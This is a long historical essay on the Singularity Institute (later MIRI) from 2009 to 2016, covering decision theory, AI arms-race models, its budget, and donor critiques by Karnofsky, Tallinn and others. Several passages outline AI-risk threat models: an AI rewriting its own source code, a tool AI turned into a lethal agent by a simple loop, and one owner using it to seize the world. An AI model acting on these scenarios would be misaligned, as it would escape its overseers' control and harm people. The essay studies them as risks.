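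Yudkowsky wanted a theory under which an agent takes one box and chews the gum. He treated a decision as the output of a computation that may occur in more than one place. To predict you accurately, the Predictor has to model the same computation you use to decide, so its output determines both your choice and the prediction. The gene does not depend on that output, so refusing gum cannot change it. The same reasoning lets two similar agents cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, even though each would do better by betraying the other, whatever the other did.

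This matters for AI because an AI could modify itself. A causal agent that knew the Predictor was coming would rewrite itself in advance to take one box, because the rewrite would cause the Predictor to fill that box. Yudkowsky argued that causal and evidential agents would both choose to imitate a timeless one on a large class of problems. A programmer who proved that an AI with a causal theory was safe might therefore have studied a program that was about to replace itself. Edge's short profile *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky* describes his aim as a decision theory for agents that keep stable preferences "while rewriting their source code".

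Software also makes the puzzle less artificial, because two copies of a program run the same computation, and someone who can read an AI's code may be able to predict its behaviour very well. This is a reason to study decision theory at some point before building a superintelligence, but it does not show that decision theory was the most urgent use of a small budget.

Decision theory suited the institute because it required no laboratory, attracted mathematically gifted readers of LessWrong, and seemed harmless to publish. Dai (2010), in *everything-list and the Singularity*, mentioned an invitation to a small workshop on decision theory at the institute. A year later, the institute's Visiting Fellows were trying to formalise updateless decision theory, which Dai had proposed.

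### Four programmes for other people to carry out

The 2010 paper by Yudkowsky and colleagues also proposed a wider agenda. They expected it to become easier to learn how to reduce the risk as advanced AI came closer, so they wanted early work whose benefits would build up over time. They named four programmes:

- Friendly AI. Computer scientists would start with toy systems such as the Gödel machine and gradually replace their unrealistic assumptions.
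- Stable brain emulation. Neuroscientists would look for ways to copy the brains of particular people whose motives were known, while others studied how to keep a society of such copies safe.
- Models of AI risk. Researchers would use economics, game theory, computer security and the study of evolution to work out how AI might grow and where the dangers lay.
- Better institutions. This covered forecasting, risk analysis, ways to combine expert opinions, and international cooperation to avoid an arms race.

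Emulation was attractive because a copied person would already have human values, so nobody would need to write them down. But emulated people could copy and edit themselves, and those most willing to do so might soon outnumber everyone else, whatever the first copies were like.

The institute described itself as "too small to carry out all the needed research" and hoped to get others started on it. The last two programmes were the easiest to begin, because an economist can model an arms race without knowing how to build an AI.

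### What the papers of 2009 found

Reinhart reproduced the institute's list of its 2009 research output, which has five papers and five talks. Four of the papers went to two conferences on computing and philosophy. None of the five papers proposed a design for a Friendly AI, though they contained some useful results.

Peter de Blanc, a Visiting Fellow, found a problem with expected value. His *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal Artificial Intelligence* considers an agent that, like AIXI, gives some probability to every hypothesis a computer program could express. Under fairly general assumptions, the expected value of every action is undefined for such an agent if there is no limit to how good or bad an outcome can be.

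This happens because a short program can describe an enormous reward. Suppose the first hypothesis has a probability of 1/2 and a payoff of 4, the second has 1/4 and 16, the third 1/8 and 64, and so on. Multiplying each pair gives 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the total grows without limit. If some of the payoffs are losses, the total can swing more and more widely without settling. The agent then has no basis for preferring one action to another.

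The usual solution is to put a limit on value, so that past some point extra lives add almost nothing. This was a problem for anyone who justified donations to the institute with Bostrom's 10^38 lives, because that argument assumes value grows in proportion to the number of people. The limit did not affect Salamon's estimate of eight lives per dollar, which counted only people alive at the time.

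Shulman's *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) addressed the common objection that countries would compete and AI regulation would fail, as regulation had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and examined how similar the two cases are. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) extended the comparison and found that states would have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but that AI would be harder to control.

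After the first American nuclear test in 1945, the next four countries tested bombs in 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. A country a few years behind could still catch up and deter an attack. In an intelligence explosion, a lag of only months might leave a rival many generations of technology behind, and the leader might be able to disarm it. The race itself would also be dangerous. An accident could kill everyone, while the benefits of winning would go to one country, so each competitor would have a reason to trade safety for speed.

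Shulman and Armstrong argued that enforcement would be harder for AI than for bombs. Bombs need rare materials and large, recognisable equipment, while AI research needed only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to monitor scientists and computers across whole countries. A cheat who won the race might also be too powerful to punish. The point about equipment is now out of date, because the strongest AI systems need scarce chips and enormous data centres, which are much easier to find than a few researchers with ordinary computers.

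Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman later modelled such a race mathematically in *Racing to the precipice* (2013). Each team chooses how careful to be, from 0 (certain disaster) to 1 (complete safety), and care slows it down. Suppose one of two teams has a lead worth 0.2 on that scale, and both know it. If each team thinks a victory by the other is no better than disaster, the leader can choose a care level of only 0.2 before its rival can overtake it by being less careful. The chance of disaster is then 80 percent. If each team values a safe victory by the other at 60 percent of its own, the leader can choose 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls to 50 percent. If each values it at 80 percent, the leader can choose complete safety.

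The model therefore gives a reason to reduce hostility between competitors even when nobody can stop the race. Less intuitively, teams in the model can become more reckless when they know more about one another's progress.

The institute's forecasting work led to a website, The Uncertain Future, which opened in October 2009. Visitors entered their own probabilities for various developments, and the site combined them into a forecast. In a related paper, Steve Rayhawk, Anna Salamon and colleagues argued that futurists should use probabilities across many variables instead of telling single vivid stories. Two people could use the site to find where their disagreement about AI came from, but the site, like Salamon's calculation, gave them no way to work out which numbers to enter. The institute released the site's code publicly in February 2011.

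### The budget in February 2011

The staff gave Karnofsky a rough budget of $500,000 a year, apparently without the Singularity Summit, which made a small profit. The table converts the monthly cost of the Fellows to a yearly one:

| Item | Cost per year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting Fellows, at about $15,000 a month | $180,000 | 36% |
| Yudkowsky's salary | $80,000 | 16% |
| Michael Vassar's salary | $60,000 | 12% |
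| Amy Willey's salary | about $50,000 | 10% |
| Salamon's salary | $36,000 | 7% |
| Everything else | about $94,000 | 19% |

The institute's tax filing for 2010 shows about $145,000 more spending than this. The Summit brought in about $159,000, so if its cost was the whole difference, it made a profit of about $14,000, which is consistent with what the staff said.

Yudkowsky's pay looked higher in one earlier filing, at $95,000 for 2009. He told Reinhart that the payroll company had mistakenly counted his January 2010 pay in 2009. Reinhart thought Yudkowsky could have earned a fair amount more as a software developer.

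Less of the budget went to the technical agenda than the job titles suggest. By the staff's own account, none of the four salaried employees was working mainly on the theory of Friendly AI at the time of the interview. Yudkowsky was turning his online essays into two books on rationality. Salamon and Shulman were trying to get the institute's ideas into academic publications. Vassar was planning a "Persistent Problems Group", in which experts would make sense of confusing research on subjects such as diet. Willey ran operations.

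The Fellows had taken on that work. They were "modeling friendliness" and also thinking about why people have seen no sign of alien civilisations. De Blanc, Rayhawk and Jasen Murray, who ran the programme, received $1,500 a month plus room and board. The others received only room and board.

### Why spend so much on people and reasoning?

The institute believed it lacked suitable people more than money. If only a handful of people could make progress on Friendly AI, finding one of them might be worth more than years of work by somebody less able. The institute emphasised rationality because it put theory first. Researchers who can't run experiments have to find their mistakes by thinking, so training in how to reason might help them catch some of the mistakes that experiments reveal in other fields.

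The Fellows programme began in the summer of 2009, when 15 LessWrong readers shared a large house in Santa Clara, California. In *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, Salamon (2009) then invited applications year-round. Applicants had to be capable, serious about rationality and passionate about reducing existential risk, but did not need to know anything about AI. Salamon worried that good candidates were too modest to apply, and wrote that such timidity "destroys the world, by failing to save it". The Fellows' projects ranged from decision theory and academic papers to popular videos and the LessWrong wiki.

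In 2010 Salamon's *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* offered stays of a week to three months, with flights, room and board. One former Fellow replied that the programme had replaced guesses about AI risk with real understanding. Another, Kaj Sotala, sat with Yudkowsky while he worked on his rationality book, and Yudkowsky wrote more of it that day than on any day before. A more sceptical reader asked why anyone should be confident that the institute would influence the future for the better, or do more good than other uses of its resources. The main reply was that nobody else was taking the problem seriously. That is a good reason to want such an institute, but it doesn't show whether this one was succeeding.

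The staff told Karnofsky that the Fellows programme had brought in almost enough donations to cover its cost. That made it a cheap way to find supporters, but donations don't measure the research it produced.

Yudkowsky's most successful piece of outreach was probably his novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. He started it partly because he was stuck on the book he was meant to be writing. He published the first chapter on 28 February 2010, the last day of that winter's matching drive, and released the novel free online over the next five years. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, at least four of MIRI's major donors in 2013 first came across the organisation through the novel.

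### What the institute preferred not to publish

Salamon's 2009 call described decision theory as one of the "non-dangerous aspects of the foundations of AI", which implies that others were dangerous. The staff told Karnofsky that they wanted somebody to build a Friendly AI before anybody built an unfriendly one, and that they worried general knowledge about building AI could help the wrong people.

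A reckless project only has to make its AI powerful, while a careful one also has to make it safe. Suppose each task takes ten steps. Publishing five of the steps toward power would bring the reckless project halfway to its goal and the careful project only a quarter of the way. Yudkowsky had made a similar point in 2004, when he wrote that faster computers reduce the brilliance needed to wipe out humanity but do nothing to help with Friendly AI.

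Karnofsky thought the institute could prove its ability by publishing or selling inventions in harmless areas, such as speech recognition and translation. The staff disagreed, saying that an advance in one useful application can speed up AI in general, but said they were still discussing it. They were right about translation. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a paper about machine translation.

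Secrecy also prevented donors from distinguishing a group that was hiding important discoveries from one that had made none, and outside experts could not find mistakes in work they had never seen. The problem grew after 2010. MIRI announced in 2018 that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", and in 2020 its leaders judged that the research direction they had been most excited about had largely failed.

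Dai compares this with cryptography, where researchers publish their proofs and rivals have strong incentives to look for errors, yet some widely used systems with published proofs were found years later to be insecure because an assumption was wrong. A small, secretive team working quickly on a much harder problem would probably miss more errors. This is a strong objection to letting such a team launch a superintelligence, but a much weaker one to letting it do research.

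### What lasted

The institute soon gave up much of what the money had paid for. The Fellows programme ended in its existing form in March 2011, and a "Rationality Bootcamp" replaced it that summer. The rationality training became a separate charity, the Center for Applied Rationality, in 2012. Singularity University bought the Summit that December. Under a new mission statement in 2013, MIRI would work to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has "a positive impact", and would build such an intelligence itself only "as necessary".

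MIRI then concentrated on mathematics. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a participant argued that some strategic insights would come only from trying to build the systems, and that technical work attracted more intelligent people than strategy did. Decision theory stayed on the agenda. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) argued that it was necessary for aligning AI with human interests, and that neither of the standard theories could describe an ideal procedure for an AI to approximate.

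Coherent extrapolated volition lasted less well as a plan. By 2017 MIRI was hoping for a much more limited AI that could do one task large enough to prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI. This plan would make it less urgent to work out what humanity ultimately wants, but the limited AI would still have to be powerful enough to be dangerous itself.

Dai argues that the plan to build a Friendly AI was bad even given what people knew at the time, because a small group could easily miss a hidden safety problem. Dai also thinks it was lucky that Yudkowsky's ideas fell well short, because if they had come closer to working, MIRI might have launched an AI that destroyed the world. One commenter replied that a large, democratic project would face the same hidden problems and probably do no better. Another thought it was reasonable to look for a solution as long as nobody built the AI without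 one. MIRI did not find a solution and did not build the AI.

MIRI (2024) says the technical work, including its own, "has gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". It still supports some alignment research, but it now mainly tries to persuade governments and the public to suspend the development of the most advanced AI. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the same case in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Fifteen years earlier, Yudkowsky and colleagues had put Friendly AI first among their four programmes and doubted that anyone could enforce a treaty. MIRI now spends its money mainly on the last of the four, and in 2024 it started a team to study how such an agreement could work.

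## Why did some who took the risk seriously decline to give?

Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell saw "enormous risks and upsides" in AI and thought it a shame that so many people laughed off the subject. But in a GiveWell blog post on 29 June 2010, he told readers who had asked about the Singularity Institute that he did not consider it a strong opportunity for donors. He planned to learn more and to attend that summer's Singularity Summit.

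Three months earlier, a reader had asked him about charities that reduce existential risk. Karnofsky answered in a comment on GiveWell's *A proposal for donors interested in causes/charities we haven't covered*, where he listed what such a charity should be able to explain:

- what the risk is, how likely it is and when it might arrive
- whether this is the right time to work on it
- who else is working on it
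- what the charity will do, with a roadmap that lets donors check its progress
- what it would do with more money
- which skills would help its staff to beat other organisations, if its plan requires that.

He thought the institute had strong answers about the risk, the timing and the other groups in the field, but its answers about its plans, its use of money and its staff had not satisfied him. The argument from self-improving AI to human extinction covers only the first three topics, so a person could accept all of it and still have no reason to give to this charity.

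### Arguments that would sound good whatever the facts

In August 2010 Paul Crowley, a LessWrong reader, put the institute's best case to Karnofsky. He argued that, for donors who want the greatest total good, no charity for people alive today could match one that reduced existential risk even slightly. Karnofsky agreed with this "if taken literally", but he saw an enormous gap between it and the conclusion that donors should support existential risk charities. He had discussed many proposals, and none had convinced him that it would do more for humanity's survival than everyday good works, which also leave people with more resources to meet later dangers.

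It bothered him that most of the arguments were "non-contingent", meaning they would sound equally good whatever the facts about the world, the proposal or the people involved. Bostrom's figures for the number of future lives show the problem. With 10^23 lives at stake, even a group of cranks that cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million billion saves a hundred million lives in expectation. A competent group would score higher, but a donor could never conclude from this calculation that funding the cranks is a waste of money.

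Karnofsky also thought that projects with results in the short or medium term were more likely to succeed, because people could use those results to correct mistakes. A LessWrong reader later illustrated this advantage with heart attacks. A 60-year-old man who is 5 feet 8 inches tall and weighs 220 pounds has about a 10 percent chance of having one in the next ten years. If only 5 percent of a clinic's patients like him have heart attacks in that time, its treatment is probably working. If 12 percent do, the clinic should try something else.

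If $5 million of research cut the chance of an AI catastrophe over ten years from 1 percent to 0.8 percent, it would save an expected 14 million of the 7 billion people alive, at about 36 cents each. But the ten years would almost certainly pass without a catastrophe whether or not the research worked, so the outcome couldn't show whether it had. The same is true of any attempt to prevent a disaster that can happen only once. Donors therefore have reason to look for other evidence that a group is competent, and Karnofsky spent the next two years asking the institute for some.

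### Pascal's mugging

Karnofsky said he would also ignore any effect so speculative that acting on it would mean falling for "Pascal's mugging", a term Yudkowsky coined in 2007. The name comes from Pascal's wager, the philosopher Blaise Pascal's argument that an infinite reward in heaven makes it worth betting on God even if God probably doesn't exist.

In Yudkowsky's story, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill a vast number of people if he doesn't get it. Even if you think there is only a one in 10^20 chance that he's telling the truth, paying him saves an expected 10 billion lives if he threatens 10^30 people. If you lower the probability, he can threaten more people. Yudkowsky meant this as a puzzle about expected value, since almost everyone agrees that you shouldn't pay.

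Nick Beckstead, then a philosophy student, replied to Karnofsky with the example of voting. In some swing states, one vote has roughly a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election. Beckstead thought it would be unreasonable to call voting a mugging, because a voter takes part in a large collective effort that does good on average. He then imagined an effort with the same chance of cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point:

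1/10,000,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

With 7 billion people alive, cutting existential risk by one in a billion saves about 7 lives in expectation. Beckstead thought that cutting it by one percentage point, which saves 70 million lives in expectation, mattered more than a good election result. So if acting on a small chance of deciding an election isn't a Pascal's mugging, acting on an equal chance of cutting the risk by a percentage point isn't one either. He believed that a lifetime of effective donations could achieve the one-in-a-billion reduction, though he said he could not show it.

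Beckstead himself pointed out a weakness in the comparison with voting. Millions of people vote, but very few were working on existential risk, so the comparison fails if voting is reasonable only because so many others do it.

Beckstead's example is a good answer to anyone who thinks a tiny probability alone makes a gift foolish, but it does much less to show that the gift is a good one. Beckstead said that other uses of the money might have a higher expected return. A lifetime of donations might come to $100,000. At GiveWell's estimate of under $1,000 per life, VillageReach would save at least 100 people with that money, compared with Beckstead's 7. At Salamon's figure of eight lives per dollar, saving 7 lives would take only 88 cents. To prefer AI safety to VillageReach, a donor who counts only people already alive therefore needs an estimate well above Beckstead's, while one who counts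 future generations can accept a far lower one.

Karnofsky replied that he did not object to low probabilities as such. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths, which is one death in expectation, if he were highly confident in the numbers. He used "Pascal's mugging" to mean a case in which the claim was a story with "no serious empirical grounding", so he could tell only that its probability seemed very low, yet the stakes were so large that he seemed obliged to invest. He suspected that he lacked the mental precision to assign a probability low enough to match his disbelief.

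Beckstead answered that people can often set a minimum for a probability without knowing the exact figure. He had no idea how likely the copper market was to do very well in thirty years, but he was sure the chance was at least one in a thousand. He thought people could do the same for many existential risks, and he warned that ignoring a risk is also a choice and could be a big mistake. Karnofsky said he could not set any minimum for the institute's chance of success, but that someone confident of even a 0.01 percent chance should reach a different conclusion.

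Beckstead's method works better for judging the danger than for judging the charity. Copper prices have boomed before, so his minimum rests on a historical record. An AI catastrophe had no such record, but there was at least an argument for it that informed people had failed to refute. A donor in 2010 had little evidence that one small group would prevent such a catastrophe, beyond the group's own confidence.

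### "Hold" or "sell"

Karnofsky interviewed the institute's staff in February 2011 and asked whether substantially more money would let them do substantially more. They said they had no immediate plans for the extra money. Vassar's proposed panel of experts needed funding but might not be part of the institute. The staff were also thinking of upgrading the place where they lived and worked, and they liked to have a small surplus in case they met somebody they wanted to hire.

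A few weeks earlier, the institute had finished a drive that offered donors an "extraordinary chance to make a difference". A charity with about eight months of savings has good reasons to want more, but the answer meant that the next gift might simply go into savings. Karnofsky decided that the institute was not yet asking GiveWell for new donors. He still wondered what to tell its existing donors, and borrowed two terms from stock analysts, "hold" for a charity that its current donors should keep supporting and "sell" for one that nobody should support.

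He told the staff that he agreed with many of their most controversial opinions, including that unfriendly AI was an existential risk, but his intuition was that their particular work would not help. He didn't trust that intuition much because he knew little about AI, so he considered the views of people who knew more. The famous ones mostly ignored the institute's arguments, and those he knew personally tended to disagree with them. The staff mentioned Thiel and Tallinn, and said that Google had hired a friend of theirs for its general AI team.

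Karnofsky wanted to see them do something that many people had tried and few had managed. He reasoned that if they had rare insight, they should be able to turn it into achievements that outsiders could recognise. They answered that they had changed direction too often. Yudkowsky had been designing a programming language, Flare, that might have impressed people, but he had decided it was the wrong problem. Karnofsky understood this but said he would still wait for the achievements.

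Some supporters had told Karnofsky that even an infinitesimal chance of success made the institute worth funding. The institute's staff agreed with him in rejecting this argument, a form of Pascal's mugging, and said that others might make it on their behalf but that they themselves did not. This was to their credit, and it made his other doubts more serious, because a charity that does not rely on the size of the stakes has to show that its plan has a reasonable chance of working.

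In January 2012 a reader asked Karnofsky whether he had changed his mind. He still held every opinion in his 2010 post. The institute had since implied that it could use more money after all, but had shown no interest in explaining how.

### What Tallinn could not settle

Karnofsky had said that a conversation with Tallinn might change his mind. They spoke by phone on 10 May 2011 and then exchanged emails until late June. They agreed to publish the result (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), which is probably the most detailed record of a donor defending his gifts to the institute.

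Tallinn gave to the organization but conceded that he did not know its research well, that its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem, and that it seemed to have enough money for what it was doing. He gave because he put the probability of people dying in an AI disaster "in double digits". He compared himself to someone with a terminal disease, who wants a cure and doesn't ask whether the research will also produce something to sell.

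Karnofsky thought that working on Friendly AI so early was like trying to design Facebook before the internet. He expected that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, people would have specialised AI tools that could redo all the institute's work much faster. One such tool he imagined was a "philosopher AI" that was superhuman at philosophy and nothing else.

Tallinn said they were trying to defuse a bomb. Dario Amodei, who joined the call and later co-founded Anthropic, thought even this assumed too much, because there might be no bomb, or it might look nothing like what they expected, and the actions that seemed likely to defuse it might set it off. Amodei also suggested that a company such as Google or Facebook might soon change everyone's idea of what an intelligent system is. Tallinn doubted that any of them would, except possibly Google, whose researchers introduced the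 transformer six years later. He expected more from neuroscientists and start-ups.

Most of the emails were about a machine that Karnofsky modelled on Google Maps. He wrote out its program in a few lines of code. Using a fixed set of data, it predicts the outcome of each possible action, scores that outcome by what the user wants, and displays the action with the best score. Google Maps finds a route in much the same way, but it doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky thought such a machine could be far more intelligent than people without having any goals of its own or any reason to rewrite itself. He expected people to build it by working out how the brain makes predictions and running the same method on better hardware.

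He thought it could be dangerous, because a greedy owner could ask it how to build superweapons and take over the world. But such an owner would ignore any research on Friendliness, and a careful owner wouldn't need it, so the institute's work would make no difference to either.

Tallinn replied that the design was unstable, because a trivial "master" program could turn it into an agent. The program might repeatedly query the machine for data that would reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere if sent over the internet, and then send it. He added that competing owners would want to spend as little time as possible waiting for a person to respond. Karnofsky thought people would not connect such a machine to the world until they were very confident that it was safe.

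In his last long email, Tallinn listed three things he thought Karnofsky had to believe: that the first general AI would be of this kind, that it would have no harmful side effects, and that nobody would use it to create another kind. He put the chance of all three being true below 10 percent just because there were so many conditions, and probably below 1 percent after considering the other evidence. For example, if each condition is 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all three hold is only 51 percent.

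Karnofsky said this was close to his main intuitions but not exactly his position. He thought it most likely that specialised tools would make the institute's work obsolete before anyone built a general AI. Tallinn's arithmetic also counts against the institute, whose research would matter only if general AI came before those tools, acted as an agent, and had a goal that its designers could specify in advance.

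Tallinn, Karnofsky and Amodei were each partly right. Developers today put a language model, which produces text, in a loop that carries out its suggestions and reports the results back to it, and they sell the combination as an agent. This is very close to Tallinn's master program, and developers built it long before anyone could be confident that it was safe. But Karnofsky and Amodei were right that AI would turn out very different from what the institute was preparing for.

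LessWrong readers discussed the exchange in *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn* (2011). One argued that a machine is already an agent if it chooses its answer by predicting what will happen if it gives that answer. Another accepted that identifying the problem might have been 99 percent of the institute's value. In that case, new donors would be paying for the remaining 1 percent.

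### The critique of 2012

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, published his full case on LessWrong on 11 May 2012. GiveWell would not recommend the institute. He now also thought that its work, if it had any effect on the risk of extinction, would probably increase it. He had three main objections:

- A "Friendly" AI would still be extremely dangerous. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the theory and found it airtight, he would put the chance of disaster above 90 percent. The proof might be wrong, the definition of safety might be wrong, or the AI might have a false picture of the world, and nobody would have tested any of it by experiment.
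- The institute ignored the difference between tools like Google Maps and agents. By encouraging people to build agents, it was promoting the more dangerous kind.
- Its scenario depended on many details. He put the chance that its idea of Friendliness would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless above 90 percent.

Karnofsky then criticised the organisation itself, whose staff published little and seemed to spend most of their time on popular books and training in rationality. He had found no statement in which Thiel or Kurzweil endorsed its specific views. Thiel came fairly close in the summer 2011 appeal, but he praised research on friendly AI in general, not the institute's theory. The 2009 theft also bothered Karnofsky, as did the belief among staff and supporters that they were unusually rational. He had enjoyed Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, but thought they didn't prove that Yudkowsky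 was rational, just as good essays about basketball don't prove that their author can play.

He still considered reducing existential risk a promising cause. He told donors that they did not have to support an organisation just because it was the only one working on their problem. They could give the institute a reason to improve by putting the money into a donor-advised fund, an account that holds gifts until the donor recommends a charity, with "existential risk" in its name. This is good advice for a donor who thinks there is time to wait, but waiting was riskier for somebody like Tallinn, who gave general AI at least a 10 percent chance of arriving within two decades.

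Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, read a draft and largely agreed. He thought Karnofsky's complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or incorrect but never clearly answered by the institute in writing. He listed improvements since September 2011, including a strategic plan and a donor database, and admitted many came straight from a *For Dummies* guide to running nonprofits. When he took over, he phoned the institute's advisers, and most said nobody there had ever asked for their advice.

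Yudkowsky suggested that the improvements could not have happened without more funding. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed, pointing out that many of them had cost very little. Yudkowsky then clarified that he had known he could not run the organisation, and that the people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded either. Donations, he said, had kept it going until it could afford to take a risk on Muehlhauser. This is a fair account of what the earlier gifts achieved, but few donors in 2010 can have thought they were paying to keep the institute going until it found a competent manager.

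Yudkowsky replied to the argument about tools that an AI with the wrong mathematics inside it is dangerous whatever people call it. He did not deny that a tool might be somewhat safer, but he thought designing a safe one was not much easier. A reader who worked as a system administrator said that tools turned into agents because people found it convenient. In that reader's work, a program usually began by answering a question, and once it did so reliably, people gave it the power to act with as little human input as possible.

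Muehlhauser later argued that the institute had gathered attention, donors and talented people, and had learned how to run a very unusual kind of charity. One reader answered that being exceptionally good at turning money into a safer world is an extraordinary claim, which needs extraordinary evidence. Yudkowsky objected that large consequences do not make a claim improbable. Global warming, for example, has large consequences and follows from ordinary physics. But the reader had meant that the claim is false for most organisations, and so probably false for any particular one until somebody shows otherwise. That is a good reason for scepticism, and Muehlhauser conceded that his argument was meant only to show why donors should improve the institute instead of starting a new one.

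### The grant of 2016

Karnofsky later abandoned two of his reasons for declining, as he explained in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. Until 2012 he had assumed that any subject as important as AI risk must have experts somewhere, and that their silence meant they had strong arguments against the institute. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and got to know people who worked on AI, he found that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of seeming unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it.

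Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Karnofsky thought the book made much the same case as the institute, but more clearly, and he expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it won much praise, and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the field's standard textbook, agreed that there was a problem. Karnofsky found the critics unconvincing, and none of them used his argument about tools. He concluded that no field contained the experts he had been waiting for. Progress in deep learning and reinforcement learning also persuaded him that agents might be easier to build than tools, and that people might not be able to see how either worked.

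Karnofsky still doubted the institute's research in 2016, when Open Philanthropy, where he was now executive director, recommended a $500,000 grant to MIRI despite "strong reservations". Beckstead, who had used the example of voting to defend such bets, led the investigation. MIRI supplied five of its best recent results. Four technical advisers, including Amodei and Paul Christiano, and eight academics reviewed the papers among these results. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research and its relevance to safety.

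Most of the reviewers found the work difficult but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared all of it to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably not be impressed without a lot more discussion, whether or not it had made real progress. It was right about the reviewers, but because it expected the same reaction in either case, the prediction didn't help Open Philanthropy judge whether the progress was real. The advisers also agreed that the research was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within twenty years. Ten years later, the most capable systems are all based on deep learning.

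Open Philanthropy gave the money anyway, for several reasons. Hardly anyone was qualified to judge the research, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, was the most optimistic about it. MIRI might bring in new researchers who would think differently from those in AI companies, and it had just begun a second programme closer to ordinary machine learning. Part of the grant repaid MIRI's staff for their time on the review. The advisers and decision-makers also broadly agreed that MIRI deserved something for writing about the problem in depth as early as 2001, when very few others did.

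A grant of $1.5 million a year would have paid for four to six more researchers. Open Philanthropy thought it could have defended any amount between nothing and $1.5 million, and chose $500,000. It therefore gave the early donors some credit for supporting the right cause before almost anyone else, but very little for the research they had helped fund.

### Did the institute damage its own cause?

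In August 2010, around the time of the Summit, a LessWrong user called XiXiDu raised a different objection. He asked how an outsider could tell whether the institute's claims were true. He could follow much of the reasoning, but each estimate seemed to rest on other estimates, and he called the whole thing "a castle in the air". He also wondered why people who obviously knew about the idea, such as the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the novelists Vernor Vinge and Charles Stross, were not campaigning about it.

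Yudkowsky told XiXiDu to read Yudkowsky's essays on quantum mechanics on the site and then talk to his smart friends. Yudkowsky said XiXiDu would soon see that his friends and favourite writers were "not remotely close to the rationality standards of Less Wrong". This made some sense, because if XiXiDu was going to rely on other people's opinions, it mattered how well they reasoned. But skill in writing about quantum mechanics is weak evidence of skill in predicting AI.

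Another user, a mathematics graduate student who wrote as Multifoliaterose, gave the example of Alexander Grothendieck, one of the greatest mathematicians of the twentieth century. In 1970 Grothendieck left his institute and founded a group to campaign for the survival of humanity, but he was hopeless at politics and achieved nothing. A defender of Yudkowsky answered that Grothendieck had been clever but not rational. An outsider would still have needed a way to check that Yudkowsky was both clever and rational.

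Multifoliaterose's main complaint was about reputation. In *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), he quoted Yudkowsky as saying that if a meteorite hit him, Vassar would become responsible for "seeing the planet through to safety", and that he did not know of anyone else who could take over his project. Most of the clever people Multifoliaterose knew who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find him credible, and seemed less inclined to think about existential risk than before. He concluded that donating to the institute increased existential risk. He urged donors who shared his concern to withhold their money, and to promise it to the institute once its staff took care to avoid claims that people did not find credible.

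Shulman accepted that the institute had done the cause some harm but thought its overall effect was good. Multifoliaterose understood Vassar to believe that anyone put off by such remarks was too irrational to be worth recruiting, but admitted that he might have misunderstood. If he had understood correctly, it was a strange position for the president of a charity that needed more donors and wanted to influence AI researchers.

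Some readers thought he had understated the problem. The month before, Yudkowsky had angrily rebuked a well-known contributor called Roko and deleted his post, and Roko had left the site. One reader called this "an extreme PR disaster" and thought a stranger who heard about it could reasonably suspect a cult. Another said the affair had significantly lowered his estimate of the institute's chance of success.

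In a later, more personal post, Multifoliaterose wrote that nobody could have good reason to think himself the most important person in history before he had visibly changed humanity's fate, and that anyone who now believed this of himself had delusions of grandeur. Yudkowsky asked whether this meant that nobody was ever allowed to believe they were saving the world. He thought people should judge the facts about AI on their own merits, without first ruling out conclusions that would make somebody look arrogant.

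Multifoliaterose then gave less than a one in a billion chance that Yudkowsky would play a critical role in his own Friendly AI project. Yudkowsky asked what Multifoliaterose thought he knew about Friendly AI that Yudkowsky did not.

Other readers disputed the estimate of one in a billion. If you are 90 percent sure of the reasoning behind it and give a 10 percent chance to other reasoning that leads to one in 10,000, your overall estimate should be about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times as high.

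Another reader imagined a machine that always prints a 1 if a claim is true, and prints 0 or 1 at random if it is false. For a false claim, the machine would print thirty 1s in a row about once in a billion tries. Someone who really gave a claim a one-in-a-billion chance of being true should therefore be undecided after seeing such a run. Most people would believe the claim much earlier, which suggests that their beliefs are seldom as extreme as the numbers they state.

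These examples help explain Karnofsky's trouble with Pascal's muggings. A person who tries to be honest about the limits of their reasoning ends up with a probability like one in 100,000, which, multiplied by 7 billion people, gives 70,000 expected lives. Karnofsky would not choose where to give based on such a number, because it mostly reflected his own uncertainty and contained hardly any information about the charity.

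Multifoliaterose also wanted the institute to be more transparent. Like GiveWell, he assumed that a charity achieves much less than it promises unless there is good evidence otherwise. Scott Alexander, then writing as Yvain, replied that a tuberculosis charity can count the cases it prevents, but that nobody could have measured the Manhattan Project in cities destroyed per year while it was still going on. That is true, but the project's sponsors could see other results, such as whether Fermi's reactor started a chain reaction, and the institute had nothing comparable to show.

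Multifoliaterose offered to give the institute $2,000 if it earned two stars from GiveWell within a year. The institute replied that it was very interested and that Vassar and Salamon were already in touch with Karnofsky.

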